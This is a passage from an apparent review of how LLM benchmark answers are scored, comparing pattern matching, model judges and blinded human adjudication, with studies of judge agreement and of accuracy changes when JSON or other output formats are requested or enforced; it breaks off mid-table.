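Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, studied how the prompt affects a grader's reliability. Four people read 1,000 responses from eight small models to questions in MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, and recorded which option each response chose or that it gave no valid answer. The table shows each method's agreement with these human labels as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect.

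| Method | No format instruction | Reason first | Fixed format | Examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Likelihood scoring | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Pairs of human readers | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

With a fixed format, simple patterns did almost as well as an 8-billion-parameter extractor. When models reasoned before answering, the extractors clearly did better than the patterns but still much worse than the human readers.

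The choice of grader also changed the apparent effect of reasoning on accuracy. With pattern matching, average accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 57.6% when models reasoned first and 57.7% when they used a fixed format. With xFinder, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%, respectively. Pattern matching hid this gain of about 2 points because it missed 8.2% of the responses that contained reasoning.

These models had at most 8 billion parameters and a 512-token output limit. Current reasoning models write far more, which gives an extractor more chances to pick out the wrong answer, but they may also state their final answers more clearly.

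### An answer mentioned but never given

Long responses can end without a clear answer, a problem that more flexible reading cannot solve. One CTI-Bench task asks models to match a vulnerability to an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. In a case from Berriche and colleagues, the right entry was CWE-79. Llama-3.3's response described the vulnerability as a classic example of CWE-79, then suggested and rejected CWE-184, did the same with CWE-707, and never settled on an answer.

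The audit's judge, GPT-5.4, marked the response as giving no answer and failed it. A pattern that extracted the first catalogue number would have passed it, as would a judge that only checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the response. Failing it seems correct, because the prompt required a last line containing only the catalogue number and the response had abandoned its first suggestion.

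GPT-5.4 graded 486,620 responses in the audit. People agreed with all 80 of its verdicts in a random sample, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could be about 4.5%, which would matter on a nearly solved benchmark. Random samples also contain few difficult cases, so Berriche and colleagues drew 120 more verdicts from two groups: responses in which GPT-5.4 had found no answer, and multiple-choice responses on which it disagreed with a pattern-based scorer. These groups made up about 11% of all verdicts.

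Two people labelled the 120 responses independently and then resolved their disagreements. The judge was right on 113, or 94.2% (95% interval 88.4% to 97.1%). It credited some responses that gave no definite answer and missed some answers that were obscured by stray text.

Berriche and colleagues also ran all the benchmarks under a common set-up that used this judge. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The common set-up changed prompts and token limits as well as scoring, so these rank changes combine scoring and generation effects.

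Trained extractors are much worse at handling responses that don't commit to one answer. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses that reasoned towards one option but concluded with another, and 1,000 that argued for several options. Under the rule their readers followed, none of these responses had a valid answer. The larger xFinder model recognised this in only 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second, and the smaller one in less than 1% of each.

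The result on the first set depends on the rule for scoring responses whose reasoning contradicts their final answer. In one response from the study, a model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then concluded "Answer: B. Africa". The readers recorded no valid answer, whereas an evaluator who counts only the final answer would record Africa. Both would fail the response. If the reasoning had pointed to a wrong option and the final answer had been right, the readers would still have failed it, but the evaluator would have passed it.

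Extractors can also answer the question themselves. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder deliberately ambiguous responses that chose no option. On one version of these responses, the larger xFinder model returned an option for 58.9% of MMLU-Redux questions, and 68.2% of those options were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. About 40% of the responses would therefore have been marked correct without giving an answer. Hiding the reference answer does not prevent this, because xFinder never sees it. MedVision's requirement that the judge quote the response offers better protection.

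### How instructions set a judge's strictness

The name "semantic" is a poor guide to what a judge will accept. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh et al., 2026), which tests whether models know the facts about English and Kiswahili that teachers need for early reading lessons, uses model judges with instructions almost as strict as exact matching. Four sets of judge instructions show how much the standard can vary.

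| Work | What the judge should credit |
|---|---|
| *EuroLLM-22B* | a response equivalent in meaning to the reference |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | a final answer equivalent in meaning to the reference, whatever the reasoning |
| Berriche and colleagues | the answer that the response states, or its most prominent or final choice if it gives several |
| Lelièvre and colleagues | an answer on the accepted list, allowing only for capitals, hyphens and spacing |

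In the train example, "a quarter past three in the morning" should pass under the first three rules and fail under the fourth, unless that wording is on the list. The response "03:15, or 02:15 if the clocks go back that night" is harder to grade. The first rule doesn't cover responses with two answers, and a judge following the third might credit 03:15 as the more prominent one. The same panel of judges can also apply different standards to different tasks. For IFEval, *EuroLLM-22B* tells its judges to pass a response only if it "strictly follows" the instruction.

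Banning synonyms makes sense when a question tests whether a model knows a particular term, but it requires a complete list of accepted answers. While developing the benchmark, Lelièvre and colleagues noticed that many models gave the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list. A later review by a Kiswahili-speaking expert mainly added missing answers of this kind.

Mistakes in a judge's instructions can also cause errors. On one true-or-false task, Berriche and colleagues told their judge to expect a letter as the answer. Its agreement with a second judge had a kappa of 0.73 on that task, compared with 0.99 overall. They found the mismatch and corrected the verdicts before calculating any scores.

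Lelièvre and colleagues record which method produced each verdict, so a reader can separate answers that met the format from those that a judge had to interpret. They first apply six patterns to the multiple-choice responses, and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checks only those that the patterns cannot parse. About 90% of models never needed this check. The table shows two that did, on the 137 English questions. The column that counts unparsed responses as wrong is calculated from the published counts.

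| Model | Unreadable responses | Credited by the judge | Accuracy, unreadable wrong | Accuracy, unreadable excluded | Accuracy after rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34 | 34 | 69.3% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40 | 15 | 38.0% | 53.6% | 48.9% |

Excluding unreadable responses slightly understated the stronger model's accuracy and overstated the weaker one's. The error can be far larger. Berriche and colleagues found that the released code for CTI-Bench's catalogue task, which excludes responses it cannot read, could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses. Both were correct, so the model scored 100%.

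### Credit for the working

A judge that sees a full response may accept a wrong final answer because the reasoning before it is sound. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues therefore tell their judges to ignore intermediate reasoning, but the instruction doesn't always work. Long responses with several valid steps or partial answers confused Nemotron in 22% of its 80 disagreements with people. That is only about 18 of 3,212 annotations, and some may have been correct answers that it marked wrong.

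Berriche et al. and Lelièvre et al. both remove a model's marked reasoning section before the judge reads the response, so the judge can't credit an answer that appears only in that section. The judge still sees any reasoning in the main response, which is where Llama-3.3 mentioned CWE-79.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were no more accurate than judges that gave one immediately. Increasing the judge's size beyond about 10 billion parameters brought little improvement. These tests used benchmarks with short, objective answers, so the results may not apply to harder grading tasks.

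### Judges grading their relatives

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the tested models in the cybersecurity audit. To check for favouritism, Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade stored responses from the nine other models. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and both ranked GPT-5.4 first.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.22 points higher when it was the judge than when Sonnet was, and GPT-OSS, also from OpenAI, scored 0.20 points higher. No other model gained more than 0.08, and Llama-3.3, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4 each lost about 0.2. This pattern fits a slight preference for related models, though it could also mean that Sonnet grades OpenAI's models more harshly. The effect is much smaller than the format effects in the same audit, and would matter only when two models are less than half a point apart.

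The judges in *EuroLLM-22B* included a Qwen model and Nemotron, which belongs to a family built on Llama. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the judges scored Qwen's accuracy 0.4 points higher than humans did and Llama's 0.1 points lower. They scored Gemma's 0.6 points higher, although Gemma had no relative among the judges. The judges therefore did not appear to favor related models, but a small preference could have gone unnoticed with only 400 responses per model.

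Lelièvre and colleagues graded short-answer questions by majority vote among judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They counted how often each judge passed a response that the other two failed, and found no meaningful preference for models from the judge's own company.

That check does not cover unreadable multiple-choice responses, which a single judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scores. It marked all 34 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's unreadable English responses correct. A model that is right 92% of the time would get all 34 right about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence of favouritism. A person could easily check by reading those 34 responses.

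### Errors that judges share

A majority vote corrects a mistake only if most of the judges avoid it. If three judges each err independently on 5% of responses, the majority is wrong on about 0.7%. If all three make the same errors, the majority is still wrong on 5%, even though the judges agree on every response.

The three judges used by Lelièvre and colleagues all agreed on 97.0% of short answers about Kiswahili and 92.1% of those about English. But they worked from the same list of accepted answers and the same ban on synonyms, so if the list omitted a valid answer, judges that followed their instructions would all reject it. Such omissions were found because many of the tested models gave the same unlisted answer.

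GPT-5.4 and Sonnet may also share errors on the difficult cases in the cybersecurity audit. They agreed on 94.6% of the responses in which GPT-5.4 had found no answer, and on 98.1% of those where it disagreed with the patterns. At those rates, they would disagree on about 3.7% of a sample split evenly between the two groups. People found GPT-5.4 wrong on 5.8% of such a sample (seven errors), so if both figures are accurate, Sonnet must have made some of the same mistakes. Seven errors are too few to establish this. Finding shared errors requires people to read responses on which the judges agree, because comparing the judges with each other only reveals errors they don't share.

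## How human readers settle disputed answers

When a strict scorer and a model judge give a response different verdicts, a person has to read it. This review can also go wrong, especially if the readers know which verdict would suit them, work without a written rule, or see only the failures.

### A blinded procedure

Hasan and Lwowski wanted to find out what two image-reading models had actually answered on MMAD, the benchmark whose scorer turned "The object is a nail" into "Yes". Their procedure has six steps:

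1. They took 130 responses, 65 each from Pixtral-12B and Llama-3.2-11B. The parser could not read 110 of these. The other 20 contained a readable letter and served as controls.
2. They reduced each response to a record with only the question, the options and the model's full text. The record hid the reference answer and every scorer's verdict.
3. A reader gave each record one label. The label was a letter if the model committed to that option, whether by letter or in words. It was NONE if the model never committed, and MULTIPLE if it contradicted itself.
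4. Two people did the labelling, one of the authors and someone who did not know the hypothesis. Both of them labelled the same 40 records.
5. They measured how often the two people agreed on those 40.
6. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled all 130 records under the same written instructions. Its labels matched the human ones closely enough for it to label the remaining unreadable responses.

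The readers decide only what answer each reply gave, not whether it was right. They therefore don't need to see the picture or know anything about industrial parts, and they have no right answer in mind to read into a vague reply. After they finish, code compares their labels with the reference answers and counts the scorer's mistakes.

This works well because every question has a fixed list of options. With free-text answers, someone has to look at the reference answer to decide whether two wordings match, but a reader can still write down the model's final answer before seeing the reference.

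### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The two people agreed on 38 of the 40 shared records, or 95%. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is very common. If two readers each labelled 90% of records NONE and 10% "A" without reading anything, they would still agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For each label, an evaluator multiplies the shares of answers that the two readers gave that label, then adds up the products to get *p*ₑ. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

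Hasan and Lwowski's two readers agreed on 95% of records, with a kappa of 0.91. This implies a chance agreement of about 44%, since (0.95 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.91. The kappa is imprecise because it is based on 40 records. With chance agreement held fixed, a 95% interval for kappa is about 0.70 to 0.97.

The judge agreed with the human label on 127 of 130 records (kappa = 0.956). The other three were borderline: a hedge, a reply that echoed an option while contradicting it, and a commitment buried in other text.

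On 60 responses from the medical benchmark PMC-VQA, where questions have about four options, the judge's kappa fell to 0.839. Nearly all disagreements were between NONE and MULTIPLE. Both labels mean the model gave no usable answer, so confusing them cannot change a score, and merging them raises kappa to 0.95. Kappa is most useful when evaluators calculate it on the distinctions that affect scores.

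These texts were easy to label. The MMAD replies were at most 16 tokens long, so a judge that passes this test could do much worse on several pages of reasoning. An evaluator would need to repeat the check for each new kind of response.

### What the readers found

The models committed to an option in only 23% of the 110 unreadable MMAD replies, but MMAD's closest-option rule marked 72% of the 110 correct. The table counts the rule's errors on all the labelled responses. People labelled the MMAD responses, and the checked judge labelled the PMC-VQA responses.

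| Benchmark and model | Responses | Gave the right answer | Over-credited | Under-credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD, Pixtral-12B | 65 | 11 | 40 | 0 |
| MMAD, Llama-3.2-11B | 65 | 23 | 25 | 4 |
| PMC-VQA, Pixtral-12B | 48 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| PMC-VQA, Llama-3.2-11B | 48 | 17 | 4 | 15 |

Almost all the scoring errors on MMAD are wrong answers marked correct. On PMC-VQA, the same kind of rule erred mostly in the other direction for Llama, marking 15 correct answers wrong and 4 wrong answers correct. A split this uneven would be unlikely if both kinds of error were equally common (p = 0.019).

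Hasan and Lwowski deliberately chose mostly unreadable replies, so these figures are not error rates for the whole benchmark. On MMAD, 55 of each model's 65 sampled replies were unreadable, compared with 29% of all Pixtral's replies and 37% of Llama's. If the sampled unreadable replies were typical of all unreadable replies and accounted for all the errors, the rule over-credited about 21% of Pixtral's replies across the benchmark and 17% of Llama's.

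The labels also allow a comparison of fallback rules. The model had stated the right answer in words in 17% of the 110 unreadable replies, or about 19. Marking every unreadable reply wrong would therefore produce about 19 mistakes on this sample, compared with 69 for the closest-option rule. Hasan and Lwowski correctly conclude that no standard rule is reliable, but on MMAD, marking unreadable replies wrong matches the human labels much more often than the closest-option rule does.

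A label records what a model answered, which may differ from what it could have answered. For replies that did not commit to a single option, Hasan and Lwowski checked which option the model assigned the highest probability. That option was right in 26 of 52 cases for Pixtral, the number expected from guessing, and in 24 of 34 for Llama. Llama may have been able to answer some of these questions correctly, but Hasan and Lwowski do not treat the result as evidence of ability, because models can favour particular letters regardless of the question. These replies still count as failures under the written rule.

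### Ambiguities that recur

Most disputes fall into a few kinds. Some of the examples below come from *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can find small details in crowded pictures. The examples of rounding, several answers, hedging and reasoning are invented.

| Ambiguity | Example | What the rule has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Units and rounding | "13%" where the reference is 12.5% | how close is close enough, and whether a missing unit matters |
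| Extra text | four characters copied from a painted lucky cat, where the reference has only the first two | whether an answer may contain more than the reference |
| Several answers | the letter "A" followed by the text of option B | whether one answer takes priority |
| Hedging | "There may be a scratch, so possibly defective" | how firm a commitment has to be |
| Synonyms | the Chinese title of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, where the reference is in English | which differences in wording change the meaning |
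| Answer only in the reasoning | the right total in the working and a different one at the end | which part of the response is the answer |

In the second case, Chen and colleagues' model judge wrongly rejected the four characters, which human reviewers accepted. It also accepted "A Hello Kitty doll" where the reference was "Cat", but the reviewers rejected that answer. A reader working under a looser rule might have accepted it.

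Strict scorers can reject people's answers, as well as models', because of units and extra text. To check the answer key of IndiaFinBench, the Indian financial regulation benchmark, Pall had a second person answer 180 of its questions and scored the answers with the strict scorer. The scorer found a mismatch on eight of the 44 arithmetic questions. Pall reread all eight and found that the person's result matched the key each time, but the working, currency symbols, units or date formats differed.

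In an early trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, Pall checked 28 of its verdicts by hand. Each time the judge erred, it had given credit for sound working despite a wrong final answer.

### Writing the rule before scoring

A team can settle many of these cases before it sees a single result. Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *EviSearch*, built a system that fills in a 133-column table of evidence from reports of prostate cancer trials. Before scoring any system, they fixed seven conventions:

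- Counts must match exactly. Percentages may differ by one point or by 2% of their value, and other quantities by 0.1 or in their rounding.
- A required number counts as present only if it is within that tolerance, and separate figures for each treatment group do not replace a required combined total.
- "Not reached" and "not estimable" are real answers, different from a blank.
- A category label counts as present if the components named in the answer imply it.
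- In columns that need an exact match, details in brackets in the reference are optional.
- In yes/no columns, a blank means the same as "No".
- Where a column asks for a "count and/or percentage", either will do, but "N (%)" requires both.

"13%" passes under the first convention when the reference is 12.5%. The conventions apply to every system alike, so nobody can loosen one later to favour a particular system, but some may still be wrong. Treating a blank as "No" over-credits a system that searched the report and found nothing, though this is defensible if the table's users read blanks as "No".

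The grader saw the column, its definition and category, the reference and the proposed value, but not which system had produced that value. It rated correctness and completeness separately at 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the two. When several systems gave the same value, it judged that value once, so they all received the same verdict. If the first verdict was uncertain, it judged the item again in isolation.

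This grader was a model, Claude Opus 5, so the scoring was semantic, though carefully specified. It would count as adjudicated if people checked a sample of the verdicts. Ahuja and colleagues also found that 0.8% of the reference values contradicted the page they cited, and left them uncorrected. The full system scored 91.70% and its best single component scored 92.27%. That 0.57-point gap is smaller than the share of bad references, but the same bad references affected both scores, so their effects probably mostly cancel.

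### Two audits that point in opposite directions

*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) tested whether models could answer questions about real hospital records, such as whether a patient still had a condition or only had a family history of it. A keyword grader scored the answers, and Stinard, an emergency physician, reread 240 of them. Chen and colleagues had three reviewers check 1,800 answers from six model runs on VisualNeedle.

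| | ClinicalBench | VisualNeedle |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 240 | 1,800 |
| Wrongly rejected by the grader | 97 (40.4%) | 3 (0.2%) |
| Wrongly accepted by the grader | 13 (5.4%) | 61 (3.4%) |
| Agreement with readers | 54.2% | 96.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.18 | 0.93 |

On ClinicalBench, code graded long answers by searching for particular words, so a good answer failed if it lacked the expected word, and a bad one could pass if it happened to contain it. For questions about conditional statements, any answer containing a word such as "if" or "pending" passed, whatever the reference answer was. The answer "Not found in current records" passed when the reference was "currently active", because both contain "current".

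Code first checked VisualNeedle's short answers for an exact match after normalizing the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged only the answers that did not match, so this second step could only raise scores. Human review lowered the pass rate from 47.3% to 44.1%, changing the scores of individual runs by 0 to 4.7 points.

Stinard found that 56% of ClinicalBench's reference answers were not fully correct, largely because software had generated them. For example, the software had read "history of" heart failure as meaning that the condition was over, when doctors use the phrase for a chronic illness. Bad references caused about 61 (63%) of the 97 wrong rejections. The grader's own logic caused the other 36 or so, which is still more than the 13 wrong acceptances, but by a much smaller margin. A better grader would not have fixed the 61, because it would still have compared good answers with bad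 references.

The readers' standards also mattered. Stinard rated answers correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the published figures reproduce the kappa of 0.18 only if partly correct answers count as right. The physician accepted 164 of the 240 answers by that standard, but only 108 were rated fully correct, so a stricter reader would have found far fewer wrong rejections.

The ClinicalBench audit had a different mix of question types from the full benchmark. Questions about whether a note rules out a condition make up 27.5% of the benchmark (110 of 400 questions) but about 4% of the audited answers. Questions about changes between hospital stays, where every audited reference was defective, made up 13% of the audit and 7.5% of the benchmark. The 40.4% therefore cannot serve as an error rate for ClinicalBench as a whole.

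Kappa does not show the direction of errors. On VisualNeedle it was 0.93, but 61 of the grader's 64 errors raised scores.

### Two judges and a human on IndiaFinBench

Pall's main judge, phi4-mini, overturned most of the strict failures on IndiaFinBench. To check those verdicts, Pall compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash's on 874 responses from the earlier trial. The two judges agreed on 698 (79.9%). Pall then adjudicated 238 responses by hand: 174 on which the judges disagreed and a control sample of 64 on which they agreed.

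On the disputed responses, the human verdict matched Gemini's 56.9% of the time and phi4-mini's 43.1%. With 174 cases, chance could explain the difference. On the controls, Pall agreed with the judges 89.1% of the time, so both judges were wrong on seven of the 64.

If those controls were typical, phi4-mini was wrong on about a fifth of the 874 responses, Gemini was wrong on about a sixth, and both were wrong on around 76. Pall kept phi4-mini as the main judge, despite its slightly worse record, because it had judged every relevant response.

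DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the model that rose from last place to joint first under the most generous rule, gave 14 of the disputed responses. Phi4-mini had accepted ten of these, all of which Gemini had rejected, and Pall rejected seven of the ten. That 70% rate cannot be generalized to all of the model's overturned failures, because the sample contained only responses on which the judges disagreed.

Removing the seven would lower the model's overturn rate from 93.9% to 86.9%. The rate would probably fall further if somebody read the rest, since about one in nine of the agreed verdicts in the control sample was also wrong, but it would still be high. The tie for first place depends on a handful of responses, so losing seven would end it unless the other leading models lost a similar number.

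Pall, who wrote the benchmark, was the only adjudicator of the 238 disputed responses, so two other people independently judged 62 of them. Kappa was between 0.65 and 0.74 for every pairing among the three, and both new readers also found a nearly even split between the judges. The lower kappa is unsurprising because the two judges had already disagreed on these responses. The new readers were volunteers from among Pall's fellow students and family. Their work is good evidence that the original verdicts were not eccentric, but weaker evidence that experts in financial regulation would agree with them.

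### From hand inspection to repair

Reading the failed answers can also reveal faults in the benchmark. *AusClinBench*, built by one general practitioner, asks each question twice, once on its own and once with the text of the relevant Australian rule. In version 1.1, models were marked wrong both times in 168 of 3,042 cases. The doctor inspected the questions behind most of these and found many answers that were correct but worded differently from the answer key, such as "only if clinically necessary" where the key had "clinically necessary".

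The doctor had already turned two free-text questions into multiple choice. Converting nine more and rerunning the models on them cut the double failures from 168 to 77.

*AusClinBench* states that its data cannot separate the effect of removing the wording penalty from the effect of letting models pick from a list, which is easier. But code that ignores differences in capitals, underscores, dashes and articles would have recovered 25 of the original 107 double failures on the nine questions, so 25 is a fairly safe minimum for the number caused by the wording penalty. Most of the rest involved paraphrases that only a person could judge, and nobody labelled them individually. On one converted question, accuracy without the rule text rose from 0% to 96%, which fits either explanation.

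The repair also made the questions easier to guess. A random guesser had no realistic chance on the free-text fields, but would get the new ones right between 1.3% and 25% of the time. To keep the questions from becoming trivial, some of the wrong options came from models' earlier answers. Some questions stayed hard. On one, 13 of 28 models still chose "no exception applies" even though the rule they were given allowed exceptions.

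A later check found that the answer key for a question about preventing repeat attacks of rheumatic fever was wrong because it used a 2017 source that a 2020 guideline had replaced. Nineteen of 28 models had given the current answer and failed, while eight had given the outdated one and passed. Readers who compared the responses only with the key would have confirmed those scoring mistakes. Adjudicators therefore need access to the original source. They can't rely on agreement among models instead, because on a billing question, eight of nine models gave the same answer, which contradicted the source.

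### Cost, bias and hindsight

The usual objection to human reading is the time it takes. Hasan and Lwowski estimate about one person-day per benchmark, after which the checked judge can label the remaining unreadable responses without further human work. That is little time compared with building a benchmark, but the estimate is for short replies to multiple-choice questions. Checking a medical answer against a patient's records requires a doctor and takes much longer.

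A reader's bias is hard to remove. Stinard designed and judged the system, which adds organised facts from a patient's records to the model's prompt. The audit hid whether each answer came from the system or the model alone, but the system's answers tended to be more structured, so a reader could sometimes guess. Two outside doctors then rated the same 100 answers as Stinard, 50 from the system and 50 from the model alone.

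| Reader | Model alone | With the system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinard | 28% | 64% | 36 points |
| Senior outside doctor | 24% | 54% | 30 points |
| Outside trainee doctor | 64% | 66% | 2 points |

Stinard, who had the most at stake, found the largest gain. The senior outside doctor found nearly as large a gain, so favouritism cannot explain most of the spread. The trainee was far more lenient than the other two towards the model on its own. The two outsiders agreed with each other less (kappa 0.36) than either did with Stinard (0.43 to 0.49). A written rule about what counts as a correct clinical answer might have helped more than stricter blinding.

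Stinard's main result now excludes the designer's own ratings and counts an answer as right only if both outside doctors accepted it. By this measure, the model got 12 of 50 answers right alone and 23 of 50 with the system, a gain of 22 points (95% interval 5.1 to 31.5). Stinard made this the main measure after seeing its result, when outside reviewers objected to the original one. The change does not look self-serving, because the ratings already existed and the headline gain fell from 39.5 points. But it weakens the reported p-value of 0.019, which assumes that the researcher chose the test in advance.

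Rules written after seeing the failures raise the same problem more seriously. An early version of ClinicalBench's keyword grader passed answers such as "insufficient information in the notes" because words in the refusal matched the expected ones. Stinard changed the code to fail most refusals. This was clearly an improvement, but the model on its own refused much more often than the full system, so its score dropped from about 50% to 21.8%, while the system's dropped only from about 76% to 68.5%. The correction increased the system's apparent advantage from about 26 points to 47, more than any of the three doctors found.

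Writing a scoring rule after seeing failures can bias the results, but ignoring those failures would be worse because nobody can foresee every unusual answer. A team can limit the bias by drafting the rule on one part of the responses and applying it unchanged to the rest, including responses already marked correct. If the rule has to change after that, the team can rescore the stored responses under both versions to see which models the change helped.

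## Experiments that change the format demanded

A model that has to answer in JSON may skip a step of working and get a sum wrong. That answer fails under every scoring tier, so researchers can detect this generation effect only by running the model again with a different required format and a scorer that reads both formats equally well.

### An early experiment and its critics

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared plain-language answers with answers in JSON, XML and YAML. The reasoning tasks were solving GSM8K's school mathematics problems, joining the last letters of the words in a list, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. The table shows GSM8K accuracy, averaged over several wordings of the prompt.

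| Model | Plain text | JSON, any fields | JSON, fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Asking for JSON in general substantially lowered only Llama's scores, but asking for particular fields lowered the scores of three of the four models. Tam and colleagues used a second language model to extract the final answers, and they conclude that parsing errors were not the main cause. Their conclusion is convincing for GPT-3.5, whose JSON almost always parsed, but less so for Claude 3 Haiku. Parsing errors affected 60.1% of Haiku's JSON responses on GSM8K, so much of its drop may come from the scoring.

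In JSON mode, an API setting meant to produce valid JSON, GPT-3.5 always put the answer field before the reasoning field on the last-letter task, so it answered before it had reasoned. On classification tasks, however, JSON mode often matched or beat plain text. Gemini, for example, became much better at choosing one of 49 diagnoses.

In *Say What You Mean*, a reply published by the company .txt, Kurt points out that one of the JSON prompts told the model "You must use the tool" without mentioning JSON, naming a tool or listing any fields. The company makes Outlines, a library that forces a model's output to fit a pattern. With rewritten prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better when Outlines enforced the structure: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking objects. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so the four-point difference is six answers.

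Kurt also rescored one stored set of plain-text responses from the original study. Accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the original model-based extractor and 61% with a few looser patterns. The choice of parser could therefore change measured accuracy more than many of the disputed format effects do.

However, Kurt's reply tested a narrower question than the original study. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that Kurt's "unstructured" prompt also asked for JSON on two of the three tasks, so those comparisons measured the effect of enforcing JSON but not of asking for it. When Castillo rewrote the prompts so that the unstructured condition used plain text, Kurt's conclusion still held for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini on the object-tracking task, where accuracy was 95.1% in plain text and 89.8% in enforced JSON. With three worked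 examples in the prompt, the gap widened, with 92.7% in plain text and 65.9% in enforced JSON.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Enforcement usually means constrained decoding, which changes the token probabilities each time the model chooses its next token. If the model gives token *x* the probability *p*(*x*), the software changes this to *p*(*x*)/*Z* when the grammar allows *x* and to 0 when it does not, where *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens. If the model would have written valid JSON anyway, *Z* is close to 1 and enforcement changes very little.

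*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately. It tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models on 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with one place for reasoning and one for the answer. A correct answer counted even if the format was invalid. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with free-form answers, with hidden reasoning switched off.

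| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
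| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Every open-weight model lost accuracy on average. The three newer commercial models lost none when the prompt merely asked for a format, and their largest gains were on the logic puzzles. GPT-5.4 nano's large loss when a format was enforced came from formats other than JSON. With an XML grammar, its mathematics score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

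For the open-weight models, requesting the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone. Enforcement had a larger effect in some cases. On mathematics in JSON, the published figures imply that the six models lost an average of 6.6 points with the request alone and 11.0 when the software also enforced the format.

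Enforcing the format would probably raise strict scores substantially but lower semantic scores slightly. Enforcement increased the share of valid responses from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If validity and correctness were unrelated, the share of responses that were both valid and correct would rise from about 32% to 51%.

About a third of the loss that the study first measured on mathematics came from the scorer rather than from what the models generated. The first scorer used fixed rules and often missed right answers surrounded by markup. A model judge accepted 10.5% of Markdown responses that the rules had failed, compared with 3.3% of free-form ones. Switching to the judge cut the average loss from 10.1 points to 6.6.

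Asking for LaTeX also lowered the judged quality of five models' writing, by 4.8 to 15.7 points. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, which suggests that the prose itself was worse.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reaches the opposite conclusion, that enforcing a format lowers scores more than requesting it. On 200 GSM8K problems, asking three open-weight models for JSON did little harm and sometimes helped, while enforcing a grammar lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. *The Format Tax* also tested Qwen3 8B, on harder mathematics, and found that requesting JSON lowered its score by 9.1 points and enforcement lowered it by a further 6.5. The difficulty of the questions may explain part of this disagreement, but three models are too few to say which result is more typical. Training may also matter. Schall and de Melo,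 in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models and found that enforcement often helped base models but frequently hurt instruction-tuned ones on generation tasks.

### A control for long instructions

Prompts that demand JSON are often longer than prompts that don't, so a drop in accuracy could come from the length of the instructions. Fan (2026) controls for this in *Capacity, Not Format* with a prompt that asks for the same content as the JSON prompt, but in ordinary prose. The JSON prompt has 1,774 characters and requires a restatement of the problem, lists of known and unknown values, a strategy, numbered steps with a check on each, and a final verification. The prose prompt has 1,280 characters. A third prompt, of 82 characters, asks the model to think step by step and give a number.

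The table shows accuracy on 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
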